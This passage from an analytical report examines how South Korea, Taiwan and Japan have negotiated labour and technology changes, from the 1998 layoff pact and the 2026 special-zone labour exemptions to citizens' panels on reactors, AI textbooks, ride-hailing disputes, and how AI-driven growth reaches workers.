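The acting leader of the KCTU, the more militant union federation, had signed the pact, but on 9 February 184 of the 272 delegates present voted against it. The leaders resigned, and their replacements called a general strike for 13 February but cancelled it the day before, amid widespread fear of national bankruptcy. Parliament passed the layoff law on 14 February. The delegates were not punished for rejecting the pact, but their vote did not help workers facing redundancy.

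The KCTU returned to the tripartite commission that summer and left for good in February 1999. By then unemployment had risen from under 3 per cent to more than 8, and by the end of 1999 over half of all employees were in temporary or daily jobs. The crisis would have destroyed many jobs under any law, and the pact did require employers to give notice, consult and choose fairly whom to dismiss. Still, employers got what they wanted within eight days, while some of the unions' demands took more than twenty years to be met.

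The gains and losses from the bargain also went to different people. The labour movement won legal teachers' unions and the right to back a political party, but these did little for a 45-year-old welder who lost his job in 1998 and had more reason than anyone to vote no.

Two later attempts made the distrust worse. In September 2015 the FKTU, the more moderate federation, signed a tripartite accord on labour reform. The next day the ruling party introduced bills that the FKTU said went beyond what it had agreed, and the federation pulled out the following January. In July 2020 the KCTU's chair negotiated a pact on the Covid pandemic, but opponents in his own federation blocked his way to the signing ceremony. Delegates then rejected the pact by 805 votes to 499, and he resigned.

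### The mega special zones

In June 2026 President Lee Jae-myung announced three "mega projects" and described spreading growth to the regions as a survival strategy. The government wants to create special zones for chips, robots, AI data centres and other industries, including the area around the four memory plants planned for the south-west. According to *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* (김, 2026), companies in a zone could choose from about 320 exemptions from ordinary rules.

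Most of these exemptions concern matters such as building permits, but three would change the terms of people's work:

1. The top 3 per cent of research and development staff could work beyond the 52-hour limit.
2. Companies could average flexible working hours over six months instead of three, so a very long spring could be offset by a quiet summer.
3. Employers could keep people on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two. A worker whom a company keeps past the limit generally becomes permanent, so some people would wait twice as long for a secure job.

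On 15 September the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, proposed tripartite talks on these exemptions alone. Kim had once led the KCTU, and his ministry insisted that the government had not decided the outcome in advance. The FKTU agreed at once, and on 17 September the KCTU's executive decided to join what was reported as its first tripartite talks in six years (한, 2026, *민주노총, 메가특구 사회적 대화 참여키로…코로나19 이후 6년만*). The talks began on 22 September between officials from four ministries and offices, the two federations and two employers' bodies, with one or two sessions planned each week (박, 2026, *메가특구 노동특례 노사정 대화 첫발…주 1~2회 실무협의*).

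### The walkout of 7 October

Joining talks on one bill was easier for the KCTU than rejoining the standing council, which it had stayed out of for 27 years. Its chair, Yang Kyung-soo, asked a special meeting of delegates on 7 October to consider rejoining. Under his motion, the KCTU would return only if the council worked by consensus, guaranteed places for industry-wide unions, and changed its name. Consensus mattered most because it would give the KCTU something close to a veto within the council.

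The federation's planning chief, Yoo Hyun-ju, argued that members needed a national forum to deal with the move to AI, which no company's union could handle alone. She also wanted influence over the Future Response Fund and the mega projects. 최 (2026), in *민주노총 사회적 대화기구 복귀 안건 표결, '반대파 퇴장'에 무산*, reports replies from several opponents. Lee Chang-bae, who leads a union of drivers for hire, said the government talked of dialogue while taking bargaining rights away, citing a guideline that removed performance bonuses from collective bargaining. Kim Min-young of the teachers' union did not oppose dialogue but thought the unions had to fight for fairer terms before joining it.

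Opponents had already tried to pull the federation out of the talks on the zones. Kim Mi-ok, head of the union branch at the logistics firm Hyundai Glovis, objected that the government had set a year-end deadline for the bill. She predicted that the unions would be window dressing for a government and employers already on the same side, and would lose their chance to fight (이, 2026, *민주노총 경사노위 참여 논의, 정족수 미달로 무산*). Only 360 of the 1,060 delegates present supported her.

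That vote suggested that Yang's motion would pass. After about three hours of debate, some 250 delegates left, complaining that the discussion had been too short. By Yonhap's count (2026), 790 of 1,766 delegates were still in the hall, 94 fewer than the majority that the rules required, so they did not vote on the motion. (이 gives the quorum as 787, but that looks like the number present.)

A determined minority had stopped a decision that most of the delegates seemed to want. In a KCTU survey published a week earlier, 87.8 per cent of the members who answered favoured bargaining at national level, but many of them distrusted the existing council. Yang seemed to understand their distrust, and said on the radio the next day that governments had used earlier talks as a pretext for cutting workers' rights. Delegates feared that ministers would go ahead without the council's agreement, according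 to 허 (2026), *'사회적대화 참여 불발' 양경수 "기울어진 운동장 들어가자니 우려·걱정 많은 듯"*.

He was less understanding in a statement on 9 October, accusing those who had walked out of creating the outcome the government and business would welcome most. Nineteen of the roughly 50 members of the federation's executive replied that he was to blame, because he had invited distrust by trying to get the KCTU to endorse Lee in the last presidential election. A union leader allied with the government has the same difficulty in Seoul as in Singapore, but in Seoul his members can say so and vote him out.

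### A bill in the middle of the talks

On 20 October, while the talks were still going on, the ruling party tabled a bill containing the labour exemptions and also put forward a version without them. Both federations condemned the move, which seems similar to what happened in 2015. Six business groups objected to the version without the exemptions because they regard the exemptions as essential to competing abroad (박, 2026, *경제6단체 "노동특례 빠진 초광역특구법, 매우 유감"*).

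The party's floor leader, Han Byung-do, promised proper deliberation and declined to set a date for passing the law. Three days later, officials said they aimed to pass it in the current session of parliament and to designate the zones in the first half of 2027. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the unions had good reason to believe the second, which gave a timetable.

The talks only then reached the difficult subjects. On 2 November negotiators agreed to discuss working hours second and types of employment third (최, 2026, *'주 52시간 예외', '비정규직 규제 완화' 초광역특구법 노사정 논의 본격화*). The next day the labour minister told the KCTU that the bill would go ahead on the basis of agreement in the talks, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). If he meant that labour exemptions would require the unions' agreement, he was offering them joint decision-making, far more than South Korean unions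 had in 1998, though he does not control the ruling party's votes.

The FKTU, which had signed a policy alliance with Lee's party before the 2025 election, lost patience too. At a rally on 7 November, its chair, Kim Dong-myeong, gave the government until the end of the year to deliver legislation, above all a later retirement age. Otherwise, he said, the federation would tear up the alliance agreement and campaign against the government. He also complained that a government claiming to stand for popular sovereignty was becoming one for companies, according to 허 (2026), in *정부·여당 발맞춘 한국노총, 이대론 파국? "성과 없으면 정책연대서 찢어버릴것"*.

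The FKTU and the NTUC are both allies of a ruling party, but the FKTU can leave the talks and has just named a date on which it might. Its continued presence is therefore better evidence than the NTUC's that it thinks the talks are worth having. It may be bluffing, though, and ministers will stop listening to a federation that threatens to leave every few years and then returns.

### The KCTU's election

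Yang dropped the idea of an online vote on the council and left the question to the federation's leadership election, in which all members can vote. 최 (2026) reports in *민주노총 위원장 결선, 엄길용 vs 양경수…최대 쟁점은 '사회적 대화'* that 64.58 per cent of 975,279 members voted. Yang, who is seeking a third term, came first with about 36 per cent. Eom Gil-yong, a former head of the public service and transport workers' union, had about 32 per cent.

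Yang promises to call an online delegates' meeting on tripartite bargaining as soon as he wins. Eom wants to negotiate with the government alone, because he believes the KCTU has repeatedly made concessions in talks that included employers. He argues that on the zones the federation "missed even the moment to fight back by staying at the table". Kim (2026) reports in *KCTU runoff begins Sunday as candidates clash over social dialogue* that both eliminated candidates now support Eom. They had about 170,000 votes between them, and Yang led by only 27,000, so Eom will win if most of their supporters vote for him.

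A weakness of Eom's plan is that companies would use the exemptions without being obliged to honour a deal they had taken no part in. The claim that the talks achieved nothing also seems too strong. The ruling party tabled a version without the labour exemptions, and its floor leader at least dropped the deadline in public, though nobody can show that the unions' presence caused either.

Voting in the runoff opened on 6 December and closes on the 10th (소, 2026, *민주노총, 10일까지 차기 위원장 결선 투표*). Members are judging Yang's six years in office as well as choosing a policy on tripartite talks, but the ballot is secret, so hundreds of thousands of workers can safely say no.

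### Leaders who sign and members who pay

In 1998 a few leaders signed a pact whose costs fell on people who were not in the room. In 2026 Yang wanted a seat in order to influence AI policy and a very large public fund, which might help members some years from now. The costs on the table were immediate, and they would fall on research engineers and on people with fixed-term contracts. Very few fixed-term workers belong to any union, so neither federation can really claim to speak for them. (Citizens' assemblies, which pick members of the public by lot, are one way of reaching such people.)

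A deadline makes this worse because it changes what each side can expect if the talks fail. If parliament will pass the exemptions in December regardless, employers can get them by waiting. They then have no reason to offer shorter hours or extra pay in return, and the unions' signature only makes the exemptions more respectable. Employers do have to offer something if parliament will pass nothing on labour without an agreement. The unions can judge which is the case only from how the government behaves, and its introduction of the bill in October suggested that it would not wait for an agreement.

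Singapore avoids the risk of union members rejecting an agreement by letting their leaders sign without their approval. In Italy, by contrast, unions put a pension reform to a workplace vote in 1995. They had struck against an earlier reform in 1994, then negotiated a milder one with a new government. About 4.5 million people voted, and nearly two-thirds said yes. Most metalworkers voted no but largely accepted the result, and the industrial relations scholar Lucio Baccaro attributes their acceptance to the vote itself. Hyundai's union members also went back to work after a ballot in which nearly two-fifths of voters were on the losing side.

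A ballot can also defeat a deal, as one might have in 1998. That is a drawback if the aim is to pass a law, but a government that wants to claim workers' consent has to accept the risk that they will vote no.

### The cost of waiting

The government replies that delay harms workers too. An official in charge of chip policy said in October that competition in semiconductors had become a fight against time, and that the president had spoken of a blitz. Preparing an industrial estate for chips takes more than ten years, which the government wants to cut to five. If demand for AI chips fades before the factories open, the south-west will lose the jobs, and the people who would have filled them have no vote in the KCTU. The case for speed was even stronger in 1998, because foreign lenders were deciding week by week whether to keep their money in the country.

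This is a good argument for hurrying with land, power lines and permits, but a much weaker one for hurrying to change working hours. The government does not expect to designate any zones before 2027, and the plants will take years to build. The ruling party has produced a bill that would create the zones without the labour exemptions, so parliament could pass it now and return to the exemptions when the talks finish. Employers object that the zones will attract less investment without the exemptions. They may be right, but they have not estimated how much less, and engineers asked to work more than 52 hours a week could reasonably want to see an estimate.

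The regular session of parliament ends on 9 December, one day before the KCTU's members finish voting. Lawmakers can call an extra session afterwards, and the FKTU's ultimatum runs out at the end of the month.

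## Asking the public before the decision, and rollouts that did not

A national bargain between government, employers and unions covers only people who have representatives, and even a union can fail to reach a decision, as the KCTU did when a walkout left its October meeting without a quorum. Governments can also ask the public directly. Voters in Maki stopped a reactor in 1996, helped by the town's ownership of part of the site. South Korea and Taiwan later tried national consultations, South Korea with a panel of citizens drawn by lot and Taiwan with an open online poll. In two other South Korean cases, AI textbooks and app-based rides, the promoters went ahead without the agreement of the people most affected, and parliament later undid most of what they had built.

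| | When people were asked | Could they say no? | Did the answer bind the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin-Kori reactors, 2017 | With the reactors 29% built and work paused | Yes, to these two reactors | By the president's promise, not by law |
| Uber in Taiwan, 2015 | Two years after Uber arrived, before the new rules | They could reject particular terms | No, but the ministry had to respond |
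| AI textbooks, 2023–25 | After the ministry had announced them | Not at first; schools could from 2025 | Parliament overruled the ministry |
| Carpools and Tada, 2018–20 | Taxi drivers after a trial had begun, riders never | Drivers forced the issue by protesting | Parliament wrote the drivers' main demands into law |

### A citizens' panel on two unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in promised in his 2017 presidential campaign to scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction near Ulsan. Their builders had already spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) by the time he took office. In June he said that citizens would decide and that he would accept their decision unconditionally (Huang, Chen and Park 2021, *Democratic innovations as a party tool*). Construction stopped in July.

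Participedia, an online archive of public consultations, describes how a nine-member committee chose the panel. Both campaigns could object to candidates for the committee. It surveyed 20,000 people, and 5,981 said they were interested in taking part. From these the committee drew 500 at random, keeping the right proportions by gender, age and opinion of the reactors, so that keen volunteers from one side could not dominate. Of the 500, 478 came to the first meeting and 471 stayed to the end.

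The panel studied for a month. Its 70-page sourcebook had one chapter from each campaign, and the committee reversed the order of the two chapters in half the copies. Members also had 11 video lectures and a service for answering questions. From 13 to 15 October they met in Cheonan and discussed safety, the environment and the economy in groups of nine or ten. Each group could put one question to each side. Members complained that an hour was too short for everyone to speak, and that they spent much of it drafting the question.

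The committee surveyed the members at each stage.

| Survey | Resume building | Stop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the three-day forum | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the forum | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final question, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

Both sides gained from the undecided, but supporters of construction gained nearly twice as much. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) counts about 130 undecided members before the forum and 13 after it. The committee's chairman said that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

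Asked about nuclear power more broadly, 53.2 per cent of the panel wanted South Korea to reduce it, 35.5 per cent wanted to keep it at the same level and 9.7 per cent wanted to expand it. So the panel wanted to finish these reactors and then have less nuclear power. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, thinks that members chose what was practical, because the country could not switch to renewable energy at once. *The Dissolve's nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, by a journalist who opposed the reactors, instead argues that people offered a range of options tend to avoid the extremes. The surveys can't settle which explanation is right, though a member who reasoned as Isozaki suggests would have given the same two answers.

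### Whether the losing side accepted the result

Many environmental groups said they respected the decision, while stressing the vote to reduce nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that Moon asked people who had voted for his pledge to accept the decision too. A month earlier, according to the Korean Nuclear Society's *신고리 5,6호기 건설재개 측 대표단 입장* (2017), the groups had threatened to withdraw, and the campaign for construction had challenged them to say whether they would accept the result.

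The groups had reasons to feel unfairly treated. The government chose the question, which covered only two reactors, while the groups wanted to debate nuclear power as a whole. They had also asked for the panel to give more weight to young people, residents near the plants and people from Miryang, where KEPCO had forced through its power line. The committee instead selected panelists in proportion to population, which is fair by one standard but left the people most exposed to an accident with very few votes. Huang and colleagues add that the pro-nuclear side had more money and friendlier experts and media.

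It also mattered that construction had already begun. The Dissolve's journalist complains that the industry kept returning to the 1.6 trillion won already spent, which was gone whatever the panel decided. This is a fair criticism of some of the arguments, but finishing a part-built reactor does cost less than building a new one. The whole project was to cost about 8.6 trillion won, so the country could have two reactors for a further 7 trillion. Critics on the other side thought the pause itself pressured panel members to vote against construction. Neither complaint would have arisen if Moon had asked the public before work began.

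The promise of a binding result probably helped keep the losing side in the process. Shin and Lee (2021), in *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, compared two Korean consultations on nuclear policy and found that consultations work better when participants expect the government to accept the outcome. In 2018 the government held a similar exercise on university admissions. 주, 이 and colleagues (2019), in *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구*, a Hanyang University study, call it a failure because its result did not shape policy. They also report the charge that governments use such panels to dodge responsibility. The charge could be made against Moon, since the panel released him from a campaign promise that had become expensive.

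The government carried out the half of the verdict that concerned construction. Work resumed, and a citizens' group has monitored it since 2018, according to the Asia Business Daily. The first of the two reactors, now called Saeul 3, received its operating permit in December 2025.

The other half, the reduction of nuclear power, did not last. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea's 'unstable' nuclear energy policy* (2023) explains that Moon's party never put it into law and that the next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, reversed it after taking office in 2022. Public opinion had moved too. In a 2021 survey for the Korean Nuclear Society, which favours nuclear power, 35.9 per cent wanted more of it and 28.1 per cent wanted less. Financial News' *Over 60% of the public supports nuclear power plants* (2026) cites two government polls from January 2026 in which 62 and 70 per cent supported new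 reactors. A 2017 panel can hardly bind voters in 2022, but the losing side had accepted two reactors partly because it expected no more to be built, and it had no way to hold the government to that.

Another consultation, held in 2020, reported 81.4 per cent support for extra spent fuel storage at the Wolsong nuclear plant, but opponents called it invalid because it excluded people in the nearby city of Ulsan, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. A government can influence the result by choosing whom to ask, which makes the national draw for Shin-Kori more impressive, despite its faults.

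### Taiwan's rules for Uber

Uber reached Taiwan in 2013 and soon offered uberX, in which people without taxi licences drove passengers in their own cars. Taxi drivers complained that uberX drivers escaped the costs and rules that applied to taxis. In 2015 volunteers from g0v, a network of programmers who want more open government, took the dispute to vTaiwan, their online process for discussing new laws.

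vTaiwan used Pol.is, a polling program. Anyone could write a short opinion beginning with "I feel", and others could agree, disagree or pass. Nobody could reply, which removed the usual way that quarrels start. The software then grouped people who had voted alike and picked out the opinions that had support in every group. *UberX 自用車載客*, vTaiwan's notice on the poll, told participants that the system was looking for shared views rather than counting heads. This reduces the advantage of an organised campaign, because a thousand drivers voting the same way form one group, and any statement they favour still needs support from the other groups.

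The poll ran for four weeks with about 3,000 participants, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Participants' points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August. The meeting transcript (archive.tw, 2015) opens with introductions from transport academics, one of whom had studied taxis for the ministry.

People still disagreed sharply about safety. According to Uber's own published analysis of the results, 81 per cent of people who had used its service agreed with one statement about safety, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not. Uber concluded that it needed to explain its safety features better. The gap may instead reflect that people who already distrusted Uber had avoided using it.

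*How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a page of notes on the process, records that officials promised either to act on each point of agreement in the poll or to explain why they could not. That is less than Moon offered, but it is easy to check. The main result was a new category of taxi that passengers book by app. Audrey Tang, the programmer who helped run vTaiwan and later became digital minister, credited the 2015 consultation with it in a conversation transcribed on archive.tw. The new taxis gave riders a more flexible service. They could charge more when demand was high, for example when it rained, but never less than the meter, which protected ordinary taxi drivers from being undercut.

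Uber did not immediately join the scheme. In December 2016 parliament increased the penalties for unlicensed services, and the transport ministry wanted Uber to accept regulation, pay tax and buy insurance, according to the Taipei Times (2016). Uber suspended its service for two months in 2017 and returned with drivers from car-rental companies. In 2019 the ministry ended this arrangement by requiring rental cars to charge by the hour or day and return to the garage after each trip. About 5,000 drivers protested. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) described the rule's unstated purpose as protecting taxi fleets. In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry had left drivers, rental companies and consumers out of its consultation. Uber had an interest in the outcome, but nobody ran a poll like that of 2015 for the 2019 rule. Uber's drivers eventually moved into the app-taxi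 category that the first consultation had produced.

Taiwan's government has been less willing to follow binding votes. In 2018 voters passed seven of ten referendum proposals that went against government policy, including one to abolish the legal deadline for ending nuclear power by 2025. The government kept its plan to end nuclear power, and the next year it changed the law so that referendums would no longer coincide with general elections. Campaigners expected this to lower turnout and make proposals harder to pass.

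Taiwan has since used consultation for AI. In March 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask about online fraud, including advertisements with faked videos of famous people. It selected about 450 volunteers to resemble the population, and they spent a day in online groups of ten while software summarised what they said. Most wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to share liability for losses. An anti-fraud law that July included versions of both measures. The consultation on the AI Basic Act was more conventional, with 60 days in 2024 for anyone to comment on the draft.

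These people were asked early, and their answers made it into law. But it is fairly easy to get people to agree on action against fraudsters, and the platforms that would pay had only a few votes. No comparable assembly seems to have considered how quickly Taiwanese employers should automate, or the cabinet's ten AI infrastructure projects, where randomly chosen citizens might well give the government answers it doesn't want.

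### South Korea's AI textbooks

In June 2023 South Korea's education ministry published a plan for AI textbooks, programs on tablets that would adjust exercises to each pupil and report progress to the teacher. The plan required schools to use them from March 2025. The Asia Business Daily notes that going from the plan to the classroom took a year and a half.

The ministry consulted people about the details after it had announced the plan, and schools could not refuse the textbooks. Parents worried about screen time, and in 2024 more than 50,000 people signed a petition asking parliament for a delay. The ministry then dropped the textbooks for Korean and home economics and postponed those for social studies and science until 2027. According to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025), it also budgeted $760 million over three years to train teachers, and the Korean Federation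 of Teachers' Associations, the more conservative of the main teachers' bodies, called this a balanced approach.

On 26 December 2024 the opposition majority in parliament passed a bill that reclassified the textbooks as optional teaching materials. The acting president vetoed it. By then the ministry had decided to let each school choose whether to use them for the first year. The textbooks arrived in March 2025 for English and mathematics in the third and fourth years of primary school and the first years of middle and high school. The middle and high school pupils also had one for computing.

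Only about 32 per cent of schools adopted them, the Asia Business Daily reports. We can't infer from this figure how many schools wanted them. About 98 per cent of schools in the city of Daegu adopted them, compared with about 8 per cent in Sejong, the administrative capital, and teachers in the two cities can't have differed that much. Daegu's education office backed the programme strongly, and its schools probably found it awkward to decline.

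After Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025, parliament passed the change again on 4 August. The bill removed the basis for state funding, and the Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* reported forecasts that adoption would fall to 2 or 3 per cent while the subscription fee doubled to about 100,000 won. Adoption seems to have fallen less than that, to about half the spring's level by the autumn. Some schools that liked the textbooks lost them too. AACRAO's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* quotes a computing teacher who had been using them and thought continuing without funding would be almost impossible.

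The government had put 1.2 trillion won into the project and private companies more than 800 billion. Publishers had expected a captive market. Several sued the ministry in April 2025, and in July fourteen of them asked parliament to keep the textbooks' status and improve their quality. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) reports that the publishers warned of layoffs. The 800 billion is what the companies invested, not what they lost, since they could still sell the software to schools and private tutors. Much of the public money paid for training that teachers could use anyway, so not all of it was wasted.

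Still, halting the two Shin-Kori reactors for three months to ask the public cost about 100 billion won, a twelfth of what the government spent on the textbooks. A panel of parents, teachers and taxpayers in 2023 might have rejected the textbooks, or asked for a trial in a few hundred schools, before the publishers had spent much. This is a guess. The textbooks were the flagship reform of a president whom parliament impeached for declaring martial law, and his successors might have dropped them even if they had been popular. A new government also reversed the reduction of nuclear power, although a panel had supported it.

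### Carpools, vans and taxi drivers

South Korean law had long let commuters share a car and its costs. Kakao, whose messaging app nearly everyone in the country uses, planned to turn this into a business by matching drivers and passengers for a fee. The government had already prosecuted Uber for running an illegal transport service, and Uber closed its operations there in 2015 before returning with only a premium service, according to *Regulation of ride hailing apps in selected places* (2020), a paper by the secretariat of Hong Kong's Legislative Council.

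Many taxi drivers had little income to spare. Those who worked for companies typically paid a fixed daily sum for the car and kept the rest of their fares, so any fall in fares reduced their pay by the same amount. Owner-drivers had often spent tens of millions of won on a licence, which they expected to sell when they retired. Tens of thousands of drivers rallied in November 2018.

The government asked Kakao to wait a year while it prepared help for the taxi industry. Kakao said it could not, and released a trial version of its carpool service on 7 December, according to *Taxi drivers in South Korea to hold mass rally over carpool service*. Three days later a 57-year-old driver, Choi Woo-ki, took his own life outside the National Assembly in protest. In his note, he demanded that the government ban the service, the South China Morning Post's *For South Korea's struggling taxi drivers* reports.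 Kakao then postponed the launch to collect the views of drivers and users, Aju Business Daily reported. A second driver died in January 2019, and in February police and firefighters rescued a third.

On 7 March the ruling party, the transport ministry, Kakao and four taxi associations signed a compromise. Commercial carpools could run only on weekdays, from 7 to 9 a.m. and 6 to 8 p.m. Taxi companies would replace the daily payment with a monthly salary. No one represented riders in the talks, and three smaller carpool companies rejected the deal because they had been left out. Parliament wrote the hours into law that August. Kakao gave up on carpools, bought taxi companies, and came to dominate the market for hailing taxis by app.

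Meanwhile a start-up called Tada had found another gap in the law. Rental companies could provide a driver along with a van of 11 to 15 seats, an exception meant for tour groups. From October 2018 Tada used it to offer rides in clean, quiet vans whose drivers could not refuse a short trip. Within about a year and a half it had some 1,500 vans and 1.7 million registered users. Another taxi driver, aged 76, died in May 2019 in an apparent protest against such services, according to Malaysiakini's *S Korea cabbie kills self in apparent protest against ride-sharing*.

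Prosecutors charged Tada's executives with running an illegal taxi business. A court acquitted them on 19 February 2020. On 6 March parliament changed the law so that rental vans could come with a driver only for tours of six hours or more, or for trips that began or ended at an airport or port. Tada stopped its main service in April, and about 12,000 drivers lost that work. More than 70,000 of its users had signed a petition against the bill.

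### Whether participation gives organised losers a veto

The taxi dispute is the best case for not asking the public first. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. If cheap rides saved 10 million passengers 100,000 won a year each and cost 250,000 taxi drivers 3 million won each, passengers would gain 1 trillion won and drivers would lose 750 billion, so the country would be better off. But a driver would give up a day's work to protest against a loss of 3 million won, and hardly any passenger would do so for 100,000. A government that let whoever turned up decide would block a change that benefits forty times as many people as it harms.

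The prediction fits what happened. Parliament passed the Tada law less than six weeks before a general election, when the votes of a quarter of a million taxi drivers and their families mattered. The law allowed new van services if they got a permit and paid into a fund for the taxi industry, but by 2022 the ministry had licensed only about 420 vehicles. That year Seoul had so few taxis late at night that the government proposed loosening the rules again. Legislators could similarly restrict an AI tool that would save every patient an hour in a waiting room but eliminate hospital clerks' jobs.

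Defenders of participation can answer that riders lost because they were left out of the 2019 compromise, which organised interests negotiated. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?*, James Fishkin, the American political scientist who devised the method behind the Shin-Kori panel, contrasted random selection with open meetings and online forums, which attract lobbyists and people with strong feelings. In a panel drawn by lot, taxi drivers would have about one seat in every two hundred, and passengers would have most of the rest.

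Organised groups can still influence a panel. Huang and colleagues cite the political scientist Ian Shapiro's warning that people with intense preferences and more resources can hijack such bodies, and the nuclear industry did out-argue the campaigners at Cheonan. Yet even the disappointed journalist in The Dissolve thought the plight of people whose living depended on the reactors moved the panel most. Members could weigh that plight against other things because it wasn't their own. That seems a better way to take 750 billion won of losses into account than a rally outside parliament.

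Leaving the losers out does not take away their power to obstruct, either. Kakao went ahead without the drivers and had to stop within weeks. Taiwan, which asked first, also ended up protecting its taxis, but it had a legal category ready for app-based drivers, and nobody died. The countries differ in other ways, though, and Taiwan's taxi drivers protested too. Olson's arithmetic also understates the strength of organised losers' claims. A driver who bought a licence from another driver under the state's rules has a reasonable case for compensation when the state changes them, and in the example above passengers could cover the drivers' whole loss and still be 250 billion won better off.

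Better design may not keep groups from boycotting a consultation. In late 2017 and again in 2018, a presidential committee invited the taxi associations to discuss ride-sharing with the companies, but the associations stayed away. They lost little, because they could still take their case to parliament and the streets. The anti-nuclear groups also thought about leaving the Shin-Kori process, but Moon had promised to do whatever the panel decided, so a walkout would only have left the other side to make its case alone.

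## Whether the East Asian record carries over to AI

The East Asian record on coal, welding robots, reactors and taxis is a useful guide to AI if AI resembles those earlier changes in whatever made people cooperate or resist. There has to be enough growth to share, displaced people need other work to move into, and the change has to be slow enough for governments and firms to keep their promises. The gains have to stay where the state can tax them and unions can bargain over them, and people need at least as much power to refuse as they had in the earlier cases.

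### Growth to share

Taiwan's economy is growing faster in the AI boom than it did on average in its miracle years. South Korea's is growing at less than half its miracle-era rate, and Japan's is barely growing.

| Growth a year | Fast decades | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | about 10%, mid-1950s to 1973 | about 1% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| South Korea | 7.1% per head, 1965–90 | about 1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
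| Taiwan | 7.0% per head, 1965–90 | 8.8% | 13.3% | 6.5% |

Cedar News' *Taiwan raises 2026 GDP growth projection to 13.28% on strong AI demand* (2026) gives Taiwan's figure for 2025. If the forecast for 2026 is right, growth will be the island's fastest since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). Japan's forecasts are for fiscal years, which begin in April. Free Press Journal's *Japan Cuts FY27 Growth Forecast to 0.9% As Oil Costs Hit Economy* (2026) reports the government's 0.9 per cent, though its headline uses the Indian name for that year. EconoTimes' *BOJ Lifts Fiscal 2027 Inflation Forecast to 2.6%* (2026) reports the Bank of Japan's 0.7 per cent.

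Forecasts for an economy that depends on chips go out of date quickly. The Bank of Korea raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 1.8 per cent in February to 4.1 per cent by November (Xinhua, *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct*, 2026). Electronics, including chips, averaged 7.5 per cent of South Korea's GDP from 2022 to 2025 but reached 20.7 per cent in the first half of 2026 (이, *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'*, 2026). A fall in chip prices would therefore hurt the economy much more than it used to.

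홍 (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"*, describes a Bank of Korea scenario in which AI investment slows, credit tightens and Chinese firms make more memory chips. Memory prices in 2028 would be about half what the Bank otherwise expects, and growth that year would be 2.1 per cent instead of 3.0. The same report describes the spread of AI as irreversible, but warns that AI services may take longer to make money, partly because most consumers are expected to use them for little beyond searching, summarising and translating in the short term.

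The more important difference from the decades of fast growth is how growth reaches people. South Korean factory wages once rose by about 8 per cent a year, but now much of the growth arrives as profit. Chipmakers' operating profits will approach 700 trillion won in 2026, more than a fifth of national income, according to *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026). In the third quarter the economy grew by 1 per cent while household spending fell by 0.2 per cent. The Bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, said that the 700 trillion won "will not disappear into a black hole", because it will return through taxes, dividends and investment. That is probably true, but dividends go to shareholders, and tax revenue helps a café owner only if parliament spends it on her.

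Taiwan's gains are spreading a little more widely. The statistics agency expects household spending to rise by 4.7 per cent in 2026, which is high by Japanese standards but only about a third of Taiwan's economic growth rate. EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026) reports a Taiwanese institute's view that the gains are concentrated among suppliers to the AI industry. South Korea and Taiwan therefore have large gains to share, but they can't rely on hiring to spread them.

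### From the office to where?

The share of working South Koreans in farming, forestry or fishing fell from nearly two-thirds in 1963 to about a fifth by the late 1980s. Many of those who left were young people who took better-paid factory jobs while their parents stayed on the farm.

Young office workers today have no obvious destination of this kind. *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* (Jun, 2026) describes a Bank of Korea report from October which found that electronics factories drive growth but offer few regular jobs. Most regular hiring is still in other factories and in services. The number of young people entering regular jobs is 15 to 20 per cent lower than it used to be (홍, 2026, *AI에 밀리고 경력직에 치이고⋯저임금 일자리 내몰린 청년들*). In past slumps young people mostly waited for a good job, so unemployment rose. Now more of them settle for temporary, daily or part-time work, so the problem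 doesn't show up in the official unemployment rate.

Some young Koreans have stopped looking for work. The Korea Times' *More young Koreans opt out of labor market amid AI shift* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent of people aged 20 to 34 were "resting" in 2025, up from 14.6 per cent in 2019. "Resting" means not working, studying or looking for work, and giving no particular reason such as illness or childcare. The percentage must refer only to people outside the labour force, because 22.3 per cent of everyone in that age group would be more than two million people, and official counts are well under a million.

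Nursing homes, building sites and haulage firms have plenty of vacancies, but moving from an office to a care home usually means a pay cut. In Japan, care workers earn roughly 80,000 yen a month less than the average employee, and most of Singapore's laid-off professionals who changed industry also took a pay cut. The farmers' children, by contrast, moved to better-paid work, which is a large part of why so few needed persuading.

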